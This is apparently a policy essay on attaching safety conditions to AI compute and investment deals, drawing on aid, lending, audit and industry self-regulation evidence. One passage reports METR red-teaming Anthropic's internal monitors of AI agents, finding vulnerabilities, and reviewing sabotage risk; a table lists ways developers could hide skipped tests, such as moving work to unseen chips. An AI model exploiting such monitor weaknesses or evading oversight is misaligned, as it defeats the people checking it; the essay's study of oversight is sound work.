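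Programmes succeeded more often under elected governments and stable ones, and less often where ethnic division was deep or the government had been in power for a long time. Using only these four factors, Dollar and Svensson could classify 75 per cent of the programmes correctly. That is a modest gain, since predicting success every time would have been right in about 64 per cent of cases. But a recently elected government had about a 95 per cent chance of success, compared with about 65 per cent for an unelected leader who had already ruled for 13 years.

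Failed programmes received about 50 per cent more supervision than successful ones, probably because the Bank sent extra staff to rescue programmes already in trouble. To separate cause from effect, Dollar and Svensson used facts such as a country's region and population, which influenced how much staff time the Bank allotted but apparently not whether the reform succeeded. They found that neither preparation nor supervision made a detectable difference, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit. Dollar and Svensson also report no effect from the number of conditions or from how the Bank allocated them.

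Dollar and Svensson concluded that donors should identify reformers rather than try to create them. But every programme in their data included a loan, so they could not tell whether the offer of money had persuaded some governments to reform.

The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), an American aid agency founded in 2004, tried to use screening to encourage reform as well as to choose which countries to fund. It compares governments on what they have already achieved and rewards those that perform well, with corruption as the most prominent criterion. Öhler, Nunnenkamp and Dreher (2011), in *Does Conditionality Work?*, tested whether countries that could hope for this money fought corruption harder than control groups after the United States announced the scheme. They found a strong response immediately after the announcement, but it appeared to weaken later as countries became less certain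 when the money would arrive and how much they would get.

The European Union's enlargement fits the same pattern. Candidate countries must meet a long list of conditions before they can join and receive membership funds, and Öhler and colleagues note that many scholars consider these conditions very effective. Turkey had much less reason to comply, because membership was distant and the offer was not credible. But membership is worth far more than most aid, and its payments follow fixed rules.

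Ranking applicants against each other can also lead the weakest to give up, because those closest to the threshold keep improving and raise it. A cloud company that wants to improve developers' safety practices, and not just select the safest developers, should therefore publish a fixed standard, its decision date and the number of chips on offer.

Even a good screen covers only what an applicant has already done. A start-up that tested its last three models may skip the tests on its fourth once it has the chips. The evidence on whether recipients backslide is mixed. A study of Latvia and Slovakia that Öhler and colleagues cite found no common pattern of weaker anti-corruption efforts in the first three years of EU membership. But a developer's next model can be much more dangerous than the ones it showed the provider, so a compute provider has more reason than the EU to keep checking recipients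 after letting them in.

### Release in tranches

Paying in tranches withholds part of the reward until the recipient has done what it promised. The World Bank and the IMF pay out many of their loans this way, and Amazon's remaining investment in Anthropic has the same structure.

The usual failure, as in the programmes Svensson examined, is that the provider pays even when the recipient doesn't meet the conditions. In the 1980s the World Bank approved four reform loans to Zambia, worth $212 million in total. Its evaluators later judged that three of the four programmes had failed, yet the Bank had cancelled less than 2 per cent of the money. Öhler and colleagues recount that Kenya agreed to agricultural reform four times in 15 years and backtracked each time after receiving the aid. The IMF also often waives the conditions on its tranches.

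Staff incentives are part of the explanation. Dollar and Svensson quote a former chief economist of Sweden's aid agency, who wrote that agencies measured results by how much money they transferred. By the time anyone evaluated a project, most of the people responsible for it had moved to other jobs. A cloud company's sales team could face the same incentives if it earned its bonus when chips went into service and had no stake in how the customer behaved two years later. Someone outside the sales team should therefore decide whether to release a tranche.

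Tranches also become a weaker incentive towards the end. Suppose the start-up's $300 million of chip access arrives in six equal parts, and its $40 million of testing costs fall evenly across them, at about $6.7 million each. As in the earlier example, skipping the tests carries a one-in-five chance of losing all remaining access. If the start-up skips them during the fifth part, it puts the $50 million sixth part at risk. The expected loss is $10 million, more than the tests cost, so testing is still worthwhile. During the sixth part, the start-up has no further access to lose, so it skips the tests.

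The provider could close this gap by taking a deposit of about $34 million and returning it to the start-up only after the last test. The prospect of a new contract could have the same effect if the start-up valued it at that amount and expected to lose it after a breach.

Despite these weaknesses, withholding a tranche is easier than cancelling a whole contract. A provider that would never give up a $300 million customer might delay one $50 million delivery, so the customer might find that threat more believable.

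### A price that moves with performance

A provider can charge more when the recipient falls short, instead of withholding compute or capital. Banks do this with sustainability-linked loans. A company can spend the loan on anything, but the interest rate depends on environmental, social or governance (ESG) targets. Sustainability-linked bonds work the same way, but investors can trade them. The Italian power company Enel, for example, tied its interest margin to cutting its direct emissions below 148 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour by 2023. The asset manager BlackRock tied the price of a $4.4 billion credit line partly to a 3 per cent annual increase in the share of women among its senior leaders.

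The price changes can be tiny. *ESG Lending* (Kim, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2019 loan to the packaging company Crown Holdings whose rate moved by 2.5 basis points, or 0.025 percentage points, when an outside agency changed the company's sustainability rating. By contrast, a 2020 credit line for the computer maker HP became 12.5 basis points more expensive if HP's credit rating fell by one notch. Bloomberg's *Wall Street's ESG Loans Charge Corporate America Little for Missed Goals* (2021) examined 77 American loans and credit lines and concluded that some borrowers were advertising their ESG credentials while risking as little as possible.

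Suppose the start-up borrows $1 billion to pay for its chips, and the lender adds five basis points to the interest rate if the start-up skips its safety tests. The penalty is $0.5 million a year, or $2.5 million over a five-year contract, while testing costs $40 million. The start-up would pay the penalty and skip the tests. To make testing worthwhile, the lender would have to add at least 80 basis points, even if it caught every breach. If it caught only half, it would have to add at least 160.

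Targets, like prices, can be too weak to change what a borrower does. A borrower gains nothing from extra effort if it has already met the target or would meet it anyway. *Issuance and Design of Sustainability-Linked Loans*, a conference paper on the early market, reports that the loans went mostly to companies with low ESG risk and that riskier borrowers did not get stricter targets.

Kim and colleagues examined 1,831 sustainability-linked loans from 2016 to 2021, worth $989 billion. For about 37 per cent of them, they could find no public information on what the borrower had to achieve or how it affected the interest rate. They also compared borrowers' ESG performance before and after the loan with that of similar companies. The borrowers started with better scores than other companies, and their scores did not improve after they got the loans. Borrowers that disclosed their targets kept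 their good scores, while the scores of those that did not got significantly worse.

The loans also cost up to 18 basis points more than comparable conventional ones, mainly because of fees. A company that pays that much for a chance to save a few basis points is probably paying for the label. Some borrowers with undisclosed targets were barely exposed to the price changes, because they drew less on their credit lines than similar companies did. To prevent this, a cloud company that varied its prices would have to apply the change to all the capacity it had reserved for the start-up, used or not.

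These comparisons cannot prove that secrecy caused the decline, because companies that expected to do worse may have chosen to keep their targets secret. *Green versus Sustainable Loans*, by contrast, found that borrowers' environmental and governance scores rose after sustainability-linked loans. It also found a form of displacement after green loans, which a company can spend only on environmental projects. Borrowers cut their emissions, but their scores on human rights, community relations and product responsibility fell.

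Du, Harford and Shin (2023), in *Who Benefits from Sustainability-linked Loans?*, found no improvement in borrowers' ESG performance. In a March 2026 revision, Du and colleagues examined credit risk and extended the data to 2024. Companies with sustainability-linked loans defaulted less often than similar borrowers, but the difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for their credit ratings before the loan. The banks had chosen safer companies rather than making companies safer. In the 2023 version, they had found no evidence that banks favoured low-risk borrowers, so this result depends on the data and methods. It also concerns default, so it is weak evidence about emissions or working conditions.

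According to Du and colleagues, sustainability-linked loans grew from 0.11 per cent of corporate lending in 2016 to 9.75 per cent in 2021, then fell to 3.76 per cent by 2024. Banks that issued these loans early attracted deposits, but later issuers lost deposits, which Du and colleagues attribute to growing suspicion of greenwashing.

A price that varies with compliance is practical because a provider can apply it almost automatically and keep the customer. It suits practices that are cheap and easy to count, such as installing security updates within a week, because a small discount can exceed the cost of complying. When tests are expensive, a small surcharge becomes a fee for skipping them. Varying the interest rate also gives a lender a reason to welcome a borrower's failure to comply, since the lender keeps the extra interest.

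### Rights that arise on breach

A covenant is a promise in a loan contract that gives the lender stated rights if the borrower breaks it. Many business loans require the borrower to keep a financial measure, such as its net worth or current ratio (short-term assets divided by short-term debts), above a set level. If the measure falls below that level, the lender can demand early repayment, even if the borrower has never missed a payment.

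Lenders rarely go that far and instead use the threat to renegotiate. In 2003 the restaurant company Chart House Enterprises failed to meet two of the ratios its loan required. Its lenders waived the breach, and while talks continued the company postponed any significant spending on remodelling its restaurants.

*How Does Financing Impact Investment?* (Chava and Roberts, 2008) examines how such breaches affected investment from 1994 to 2005 at American non-financial companies whose loans set a minimum net worth or current ratio. Breaches affected 31 per cent of the companies with a net-worth covenant and 37 per cent of those with a current-ratio covenant. In the current-ratio group, average quarterly investment fell from 8.6 per cent of the company's capital before the first breach to 5.1 per cent afterwards.

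Much of that fall might have happened anyway, because companies that breach covenants are often doing badly. Chava and Roberts therefore used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below a cut-off. If a loan requires a net worth of $1 billion, a company with $0.95 billion is much like one with $1.05 billion, except that its lender has gained the right to intervene. By this comparison, a breach reduced investment by about 1 per cent of capital per quarter, or 13 per cent of its level before the breach. The result held after they accounted for investment opportunities, financial health and signs that companies had manipulated their accounts.

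This is better evidence of changed behaviour than the studies of sustainability-linked loans, although it applies most directly to companies near the limit. Lower investment is also not necessarily better, since lenders can block good projects as well as wasteful ones, as Chava and Roberts acknowledge.

Lenders could influence borrowers without cancelling loans. They could raise the interest rate, reduce the amount available, require more collateral or ask for monthly or even weekly reports. These responses cost a lender much less than losing the customer, so the borrower has more reason to expect them.

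By the same logic, a provider can fix a safety condition that it is reluctant to enforce. Suppose the provider detects half of all breaches but would almost never cut off a $300 million customer. It could instead stop the start-up from beginning new training runs until an outside evaluator had tested its models, which would cost the start-up $90 million. If the provider did this after nine in ten detected breaches, the expected penalty would be 0.5 × 0.9 × $90 million, or about $40 million. That is just enough to make testing worthwhile, even though the start-up would keep its existing chips.

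Safety breaches are harder to handle than loan breaches for two reasons. A borrower regularly reports its net worth under accounting rules that both sides understand, but a compute provider may never learn that a customer skipped a test. A lender also intervenes to protect its own money, while a cloud company may lose nothing when a customer releases an unsafe model and so has less reason to use its rights.

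A close relationship may also soften the response. After a covenant breach, investment fell by 1.7 per cent of capital among companies borrowing from a lender for the first time, but by only 0.2 per cent among those with a long-standing lender. It fell by 2.3 per cent among companies with one lender and 0.3 per cent among those with a large group of lenders. Chava and Roberts think lenders intervened most where they had most reason to distrust the borrower. Long-standing lenders may instead have been more lenient, and large groups may have found it harder to agree. An AI developer with many lenders should therefore have one named agent who can act for all of them on safety.

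Covenants also affect companies that never breach them. *Financial Covenants, Firm Financing, and Investment* (Adler, 2025) uses an economic model to estimate that covenants raise investment by 4.7 per cent overall. But companies bear costs in trying to avoid a breach. Under a safety covenant, that effort could usefully go into better testing, but it could also be wasted on arguing that a new model is only a minor update that needs no tests.

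### Matching the design to the deal

Breach rights work best in compute contracts, because the provider supplies the chips every day and can restrict them without ending the deal. The contract should list the responses in order of severity. After a missed test, for example, the provider could require an outside evaluation at the developer's expense, then block new training runs, and terminate only if the developer still refused to comply. The contract should also bar the provider from selling waivers of the tests, whether for a higher price or for commercial information. The provider should still screen the developer before signing, while it is free to refuse.

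A public compute grant should rely mainly on screening. The few projects that train powerful general-purpose models could also receive their chip-hours in tranches. But the final model exists only after the project has used most of its hours, so officials must release the last tranche before the final test and can't use it to ensure that the test is done. They could instead require the test results in applications for the next grant, which would give researchers a reason to finish the tests after training ends. A price that varies with performance has little use here because the compute is free.

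In an equity round, the investor should screen the company first and then pay in tranches tied to safety milestones. An investor has weaker rights after a breach than a lender does, because it usually cannot demand its money back. After the final tranche, it has little financial leverage over the company. The last milestone should therefore be something the company cannot easily undo, such as a prepaid, multi-year contract that gives an outside evaluator the right to test every new model.

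## Verifying compliance

A start-up that has promised to test its models may skip the tests if it expects nobody to notice. In the running example, skipping them has an expected cost of $60 million and running them costs $40 million. If weaker checks reduce the provider's chance of discovering a skipped test from 50 to 20 per cent, the expected cost of skipping falls to:

0.2 × 0.4 × $300 million = $24 million

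The start-up then skips the tests. To make testing worthwhile, the provider has to catch at least one breach in three. Whether it can depends mostly on where it gets its information. The table lists the methods from weakest to strongest.

| Method | Where the evidence comes from | How the start-up could hide a skipped test |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The start-up's own statement | Say that it ran the test |
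| Document review | The start-up's records, which an outsider reads | Write a convincing report of a test it barely ran |
| Audit paid for by the recipient | An auditor's own checks | Hire an auditor with a reputation for leniency |
| Audit paid for and assigned by others | Checks by an auditor who gains nothing from a good result | Mislead or bribe the auditor |
| Continuous technical monitoring | Automatic records from hardware or software | Move the work to chips that the provider cannot see |

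This order holds only if the method can observe the practice being checked. A cloud company's meter reliably measures chip-hours, but it cannot show whether a safety test was any good.

### Self-reports in the American defence supply chain

The US Department of Defense relied for years on its contractors' word that they protected sensitive information. By the end of 2017, contractors that handled such information had to meet NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 security requirements from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In 2019 the department's inspector general checked a group of contractors and found that they applied the requirements inconsistently. Some had weak passwords or lacked multifactor authentication.

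From late 2020, contractors had to score themselves on a scale from −203 to 110 and enter the result in a government database. MORSECORP, a contractor in Massachusetts, reported 104 in January 2021. According to the US Justice Department, an outside consultant told the company in July 2022 that its real score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct its entry until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it, and in 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the case. One settlement does not show how many contractors inflated their scores, but an official reading the database in 2022 could not have distinguished MORSECORP's 104 from an accurate score.

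In November 2025 the department began adding a new scheme, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), to its contracts. In the first year most contractors still assessed themselves, though a senior official at each company had to affirm the result annually. From 10 November 2026, the department planned to require many contractors handling sensitive information to hold a three-year certificate from an accredited outside assessor. Government staff assess contractors on the most sensitive programmes.

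Outside certification should catch a contractor that scores itself 104 when it deserves −142. But the contractor chooses and pays the assessor, who may be tempted to be lenient in the hope of being hired again in three years. Accreditation and conflict-of-interest rules are meant to counter this. An Indian state had similar rules for pollution audits, and an experiment there measured how well they worked.

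### Factories that could not choose their auditors

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, limited how long a firm could audit the same factory, and could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Yet auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, which was less than the cost of taking the pollution readings, so some auditors presumably never took them.

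Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative at 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed about half of the factories in a new system, which ran for two years and differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
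- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool. Factories in the old system paid about 24,000 rupees on average.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

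Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at factories in the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93 per cent of factories met the limit for airborne particles, but 59 per cent of the colleges' readings exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, low enough to comply but not low enough to arouse suspicion. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

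The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Under the old system, 44.3 per cent of the colleges' readings broke the limits but only 15.5 per cent of the auditors' readings did, so the auditors reported about 35 per cent of violations. Under the new system, the figures were 38.5 and 33.1 per cent, so the auditors reported about 86 per cent. These results give a rough idea of how much an audit system can change p, the chance of detecting a breach. If safety auditors caught skipped tests at the same rates, the start-up's expected cost of skipping them would rise from $42 million, barely more than the cost of testing, to about $103 million.

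Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the factories the researchers had assigned to them than at the factories that paid them. The improvement therefore came from the auditors' incentives, not from the new system attracting more honest firms.

Factories in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the old system, mainly because they discharged less water pollution. The dirtiest factories appear to have made the largest cuts, while the share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator reserving its harshest penalties for factories far above the limits. A few extremely high readings in the old system account for part of the average difference.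 Capping the top 1 per cent of readings reduces the difference to 0.11 standard deviations, although the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

The regulator's willingness to punish factories probably mattered a great deal. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had disconnected the utilities of about a tenth of them at least once. Factories would have had less reason to respond to more accurate audits by cutting pollution if nobody had acted on the findings.

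Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each one. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers did not randomise them. The new system also did not lead more factories to submit audits. About 30 per cent submitted none each year, so a provider that requires audits also has to follow up on missing ones.

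Cloud companies could copy most of this design. Developers required to test their models would pay into a shared pool, and an outside body would assign the evaluators and have a second team repeat a random fifth of the tests. Repeating a test should be easier than it was in Gujarat, because a developer can save an exact copy of a model, whereas a factory's emissions change from day to day. Finding enough evaluators would be harder. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year, but few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and some of them already work with the developers whose models they would have to evaluate.

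### What a cloud company can see for itself

A compute provider can check some things without an auditor. Its records of who the customer is, what hardware they used and for how long are enough for the verifier role that Heim and colleagues describe, which includes detecting a large training run that a start-up has not declared.

A cloud company cannot tell from its usage records whether a developer skipped a safety test, because such a test consists largely of running the model and recording its answers, which can look like ordinary use. The company also cannot see how hard the testers tried to draw out dangerous abilities, or whether managers read the results before approving a release.

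Cloud companies have deliberately limited their own access to customer data. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) explains that Amazon and Microsoft let customers hold their own encryption keys, so the provider cannot read the stored data. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also offer confidential computing, which shields data from the cloud operator even while the chips are processing it. Their policies restrict when staff may access customer data.

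### Privacy and constitutional objections

Lu is mainly concerned about government-ordered monitoring. The Commerce Department's draft rule of January 2024 would have required cloud companies to report some foreign training runs based on what the models could do, but it didn't specify how the companies would determine this. Lu argues that such a requirement could force companies to examine training data or build a way around their own encryption.

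The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches by the government. It doesn't normally cover searches by private companies, but a court may treat a company as a government agent if it has no purpose of its own for searching. Lu argues that customers who encrypt their data can reasonably expect privacy even on someone else's computers. The main counter-argument is the third-party doctrine, under which people lose some protection for information they give to a company. Lu thinks this doctrine could cover records of compute use but not encrypted content.

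Cloud companies could raise their own objection under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Under Lu's view that computer code is expression, ordering a company to write a decryption tool would compel it to speak. A duty to report chip-hours would probably survive this objection, but a duty to judge whether a customer's model is dangerous might not. These are predictions about how American courts would apply older doctrines to a new kind of rule, so they are legal risks for a designer to consider rather than settled law.

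A check meant to improve safety could also make models easier to steal. If a cloud company builds a way to read its customers' models, a thief who finds it can read them too.

A provider can count chip-hours without reading anything the customer has encrypted, which resolves part of the privacy objection. Confidential computing might eventually also let developers prove they ran a particular test.

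When a private provider sets a condition by choice, the customer can agree in the contract to a particular inspection. Lu notes that whether accepting a provider's terms counts as voluntary consent depends on how specific and clear they are, so a general right to "monitor use" would be a weak basis for opening a customer's files. The contract can also give an independent evaluator access to the files instead of the provider. That would protect the customer from a provider that trains competing models, though a customer with no other source of chips may not feel free to refuse either form of inspection.

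### What a rigorous AI audit needs

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how an auditor would use confidential information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security and judge its practices against outside standards. The audit would cover the whole company, because testing a finished model cannot reveal, for example, whether managers ignore bad results or whether the company uses a dangerous model internally. Auditors might need access to staff, the model's internals, the training process, and records of how the company allocates compute and makes decisions.

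Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on information from the company. At level 2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors get more confidential information and depend less on the company's statements. At level 4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. But neither level 3 nor level 4 was technically or organisationally feasible in January 2026, so no auditor could have provided that assurance for a compute contract that required it.

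The independence rules that Brundage and colleagues propose address the problem that Duflo and colleagues found in Gujarat. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and the AI industry. They also want an urgent search for ways to make auditors less dependent on payment from the companies they audit. Auditors would choose their own measures, and the company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. A separate body would supervise the auditors and could revoke their accreditation.

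An audit of an AI developer can go out of date within days or weeks, because the company keeps changing its models and the software around them. Auditors should state the conditions under which each finding stops being valid. A three-year certificate, as under CMMC, would last too long for a compute contract. The contract could instead require periodic audits of matters that change slowly, such as governance, and a new review after each major release or serious incident.

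Brundage and colleagues draw on experience in other industries, and several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR and Apollo Research. They know the practical difficulties well, but they also stand to benefit from more demand for audits. The Gujarat experiment is better evidence that auditing can change what companies do.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

METR's work with Anthropic shows how much access a leading developer will give to outsiders. It began with a review of an October 2025 report on whether Anthropic's models might commit sabotage. METR received the unredacted report and a draft internal review, sent the company written questions and interviewed key employees. This let METR challenge Anthropic's reasoning, but most of the evidence still came from Anthropic.

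METR has also tested safeguards directly. In March 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents inside the company and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. A similar exercise at OpenAI in October also found new vulnerabilities. Reviewing the companies' documents could not have revealed weaknesses that the companies did not know about.

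On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team what *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access". NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the six evaluators have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, although Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it. The team does not share its work even with METR colleagues who have other projects at Anthropic.

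Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices. It can demand redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can object publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

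METR accepts no funding from Anthropic or other AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. That removes the financial incentive that corrupted the audits in Gujarat, but Anthropic still chose METR as its evaluator. Accenture, which also evaluates Anthropic's models, has a larger conflict of interest because it and Anthropic have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together.

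Critics doubt that METR can act as a real check. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, would rather have the evaluators than not, but thinks six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. He points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners.

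Two METR publications of 5 November 2026 give some idea of what deep access can achieve. They came from a separate project that began before the embedded team started work. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low. But it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a view it would probably have left out if it published only what suited the company.

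The other publication, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement, much as officials had to trust the auditors in Gujarat before anyone repeated their readings.

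A cloud company could rely on embedded evaluators without seeing the confidential evidence itself. It could ask them, by contract, to certify that the developer ran the required tests on each model and followed its own rules for acting on the results. A second evaluator with the same access could repeat a random sample of the checks and report only whether the findings matched. To address Gyges's point about revocable authority, the contract could bar the developer from dismissing an evaluator without an independent arbiter's consent, and count a refusal of access as a skipped test.

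## Enforcing the condition

A start-up caught skipping its safety tests has little to fear if the cloud company does nothing. In the running example, if the company cut off only one offender in ten, a start-up that skipped the $40 million tests would expect to lose $30 million, even if every offender were caught.

Research funders, clothing buyers and industry associations have all set conditions, some with penalties and some without. Comparisons between the two are imperfect because the groups that punished breaches usually also checked for them more carefully.

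### Research funders that hold back money

Many research funders require scientists to make funded papers free to read, usually within a year of publication. In 2018 Vincent Larivière and Cassidy Sugimoto published an analysis of about 1.3 million papers covered by the rules of 12 funders in North America and Europe. About two-thirds of the papers were free to read, according to the Open Scholarship Policy Observatory, a Canadian project that tracks such policies.

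The rates differed greatly between funders. Research Money's *Canada takes note as Europe moves swiftly on open-access publishing* gives about 90 per cent for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and for Wellcome, a British medical charity. The NIH can delay the next year's funding until a project's papers comply, and Wellcome can keep back the last instalment of a grant. Canada's three federal research agencies had similar rules but did not monitor compliance. About half of the papers funded by the health agency were free to read, compared with less than a quarter of those funded by the agencies for natural and social sciences.

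Part of the gap exists because the NIH and Wellcome fund biomedical research, where scientists already share a large public archive, and not because of penalties. The fairest comparison is therefore with Canada's health agency, which was nearly 30 percentage points behind even if its own higher count of just over 60 per cent is right. EASE's *One-third of authors do not comply with OA rules* (2018), a summary by an association of science editors, adds that the funder seemed to matter more than the discipline's customs. The health agency's rate also fell from 60 per cent for papers published in 2014 to 40 per cent for those from 2017. The agency had relaxed its rules in 2015, although some of the newest papers were probably still under publishers' embargoes.

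These funders rarely need to cancel a grant. They delay one payment until the scientist uploads the manuscript, which takes little effort on either side. Anyone can also check online whether a paper is free to read. A cloud company could similarly withhold a start-up's credits over a missing safety test, but the breach would be harder to detect, and the start-up would save far more by not complying than the scientist does.

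### Factories that could lose their buyers

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed 1,134 people, most of them garment workers. European clothing companies responded by signing the Accord on Fire and Building Safety with labour unions. Under the Accord, a buyer had to warn a supplier that refused to make repairs and, if the warnings failed, stop doing business with it. If a buyer neglected this duty, unions could take it to binding arbitration. Several American retailers refused to sign, partly because of the arbitration clause, and formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety instead.

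The Alliance could cut off suppliers too. A factory that failed to comply with an Alliance programme lost the business of all 29 members at once. The members used between 600 and 700 factories, and the Alliance suspended 179 in five and a half years, so suppliers had good reason to take the threat seriously.

In *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, Boudreau (2024) tested what happened when the Alliance enforced one rule. Bangladeshi law required factories with at least 50 workers to have a safety committee with equal numbers of workers and managers, but the government hardly enforced it. The experiment covered 84 factories with nearly 92,000 workers. Every factory already had a committee, at least on paper.

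Boudreau randomly chose 41 factories where the Alliance would enforce the law straight away. The other 43 stayed under its ordinary monitoring until the study ended. In the first group, the Alliance trained two workers and two managers from each committee for two days and approved a plan of activities. For the next six months, each factory had to send evidence within two or three days of each activity. The Alliance followed up with phone calls and visits, some of them unannounced. It warned factories that repeatedly failing to send evidence would move them closer to suspension.

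| Outcome after about five months | Effect of enforcement |
|---|---|
| Compliance with the committee law | Up 0.22 standard deviations |
| Physical safety and awareness of safety | Up 0.16 standard deviations |
| Share of workers visiting the factory clinic | Down 15 to 16 per cent, at the 62 factories with records |
| Injuries in the official register | Up slightly, mainly minor ones |
| Wages and employment | No detectable change |
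| Labour productivity | No clear change, and a fall of more than about 3 per cent is unlikely |
| Job satisfaction | Down slightly |

These gains are small. If the scores follow a bell curve, an improvement of 0.22 standard deviations would move a factory from 50th to about 41st out of 100. But the committees met more often and carried out more risk assessments, so enforcement changed their actions as well as their records. The rise in recorded injuries may be a good sign, since stronger committees can make workers more willing to report them.

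At a third visit, a few months after the intensive monitoring ended, the improvement in compliance had lasted. The factories were still doing better on safety than the comparison group, but by then the difference could have been due to chance. Job satisfaction had recovered and was higher than in the comparison group, though the increase was statistically significant only in well-managed factories.

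Most of the gains in compliance and safety came from factories that were already well managed. Boudreau found no improvement in the badly managed ones, where workers became less satisfied with their jobs. A start-up with no competent security staff may respond to a threat the same way, putting its employees under more pressure without making its models safer. The experiment also cannot show whether enforcement prevents the worst accidents, because nobody died at any of the 84 factories during the study.

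The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because it combined training, monitoring and the threat of suspension, and the comparison factories could also lose their buyers if they failed other Alliance programmes. A 2019 study of Gap's suppliers by Matthew Amengual and Greg Distelhorst comes closer by comparing factories on either side of an audit's pass mark. According to Boudreau's summary, a failing grade improved compliance if it came with a threat of fewer orders.

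### Industry bodies with and without penalties

The American chemical industry tried to improve its conduct without penalties. Public opinion of the industry had worsened in the 1980s, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care, a programme with six codes covering more than 100 management practices. Every member had to adopt it, but each set its own targets and assessed its own progress once a year. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox evaluated the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

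King and Lenox collected data on toxic emissions from 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same industry. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong to the programme, perhaps because they had the most to gain from a respectable label.

Membership didn't make companies cut their pollution faster. In the main analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members. That difference disappeared when King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, but this second method relied only on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Total emissions, adjusted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade, and fell faster after the programme began. The companies that sped up were mainly non-members. King and Lenox suggest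 that environmental campaigners and others may have turned their attention to companies without the label.

Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. The codes covered matters that the emissions data do not, such as preparing for emergencies. Still, the results fit the fear that companies would use membership as a "smoke screen", King and Lenox's term, to keep outsiders from telling good performers from bad. By 2002 the association had replaced the codes with a new management system and introduced a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

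American nuclear operators have a stricter body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. INPO inspects its members' plants. The operators' mutual insurer requires them to belong to INPO and considers its ratings when setting premiums. An expelled operator could therefore lose the insurance that federal rules require it to have. King and Lenox add that INPO twice gave its assessment of a plant to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

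Joseph Rees, who wrote a detailed study of INPO in 1994, judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. This is weaker evidence than the emissions data, because INPO covered every American operator, leaving no non-members for comparison. Nuclear power also had fewer companies than the chemical industry, and regulation limited competition between them. These conditions may have contributed more to INPO's success than the penalties did.

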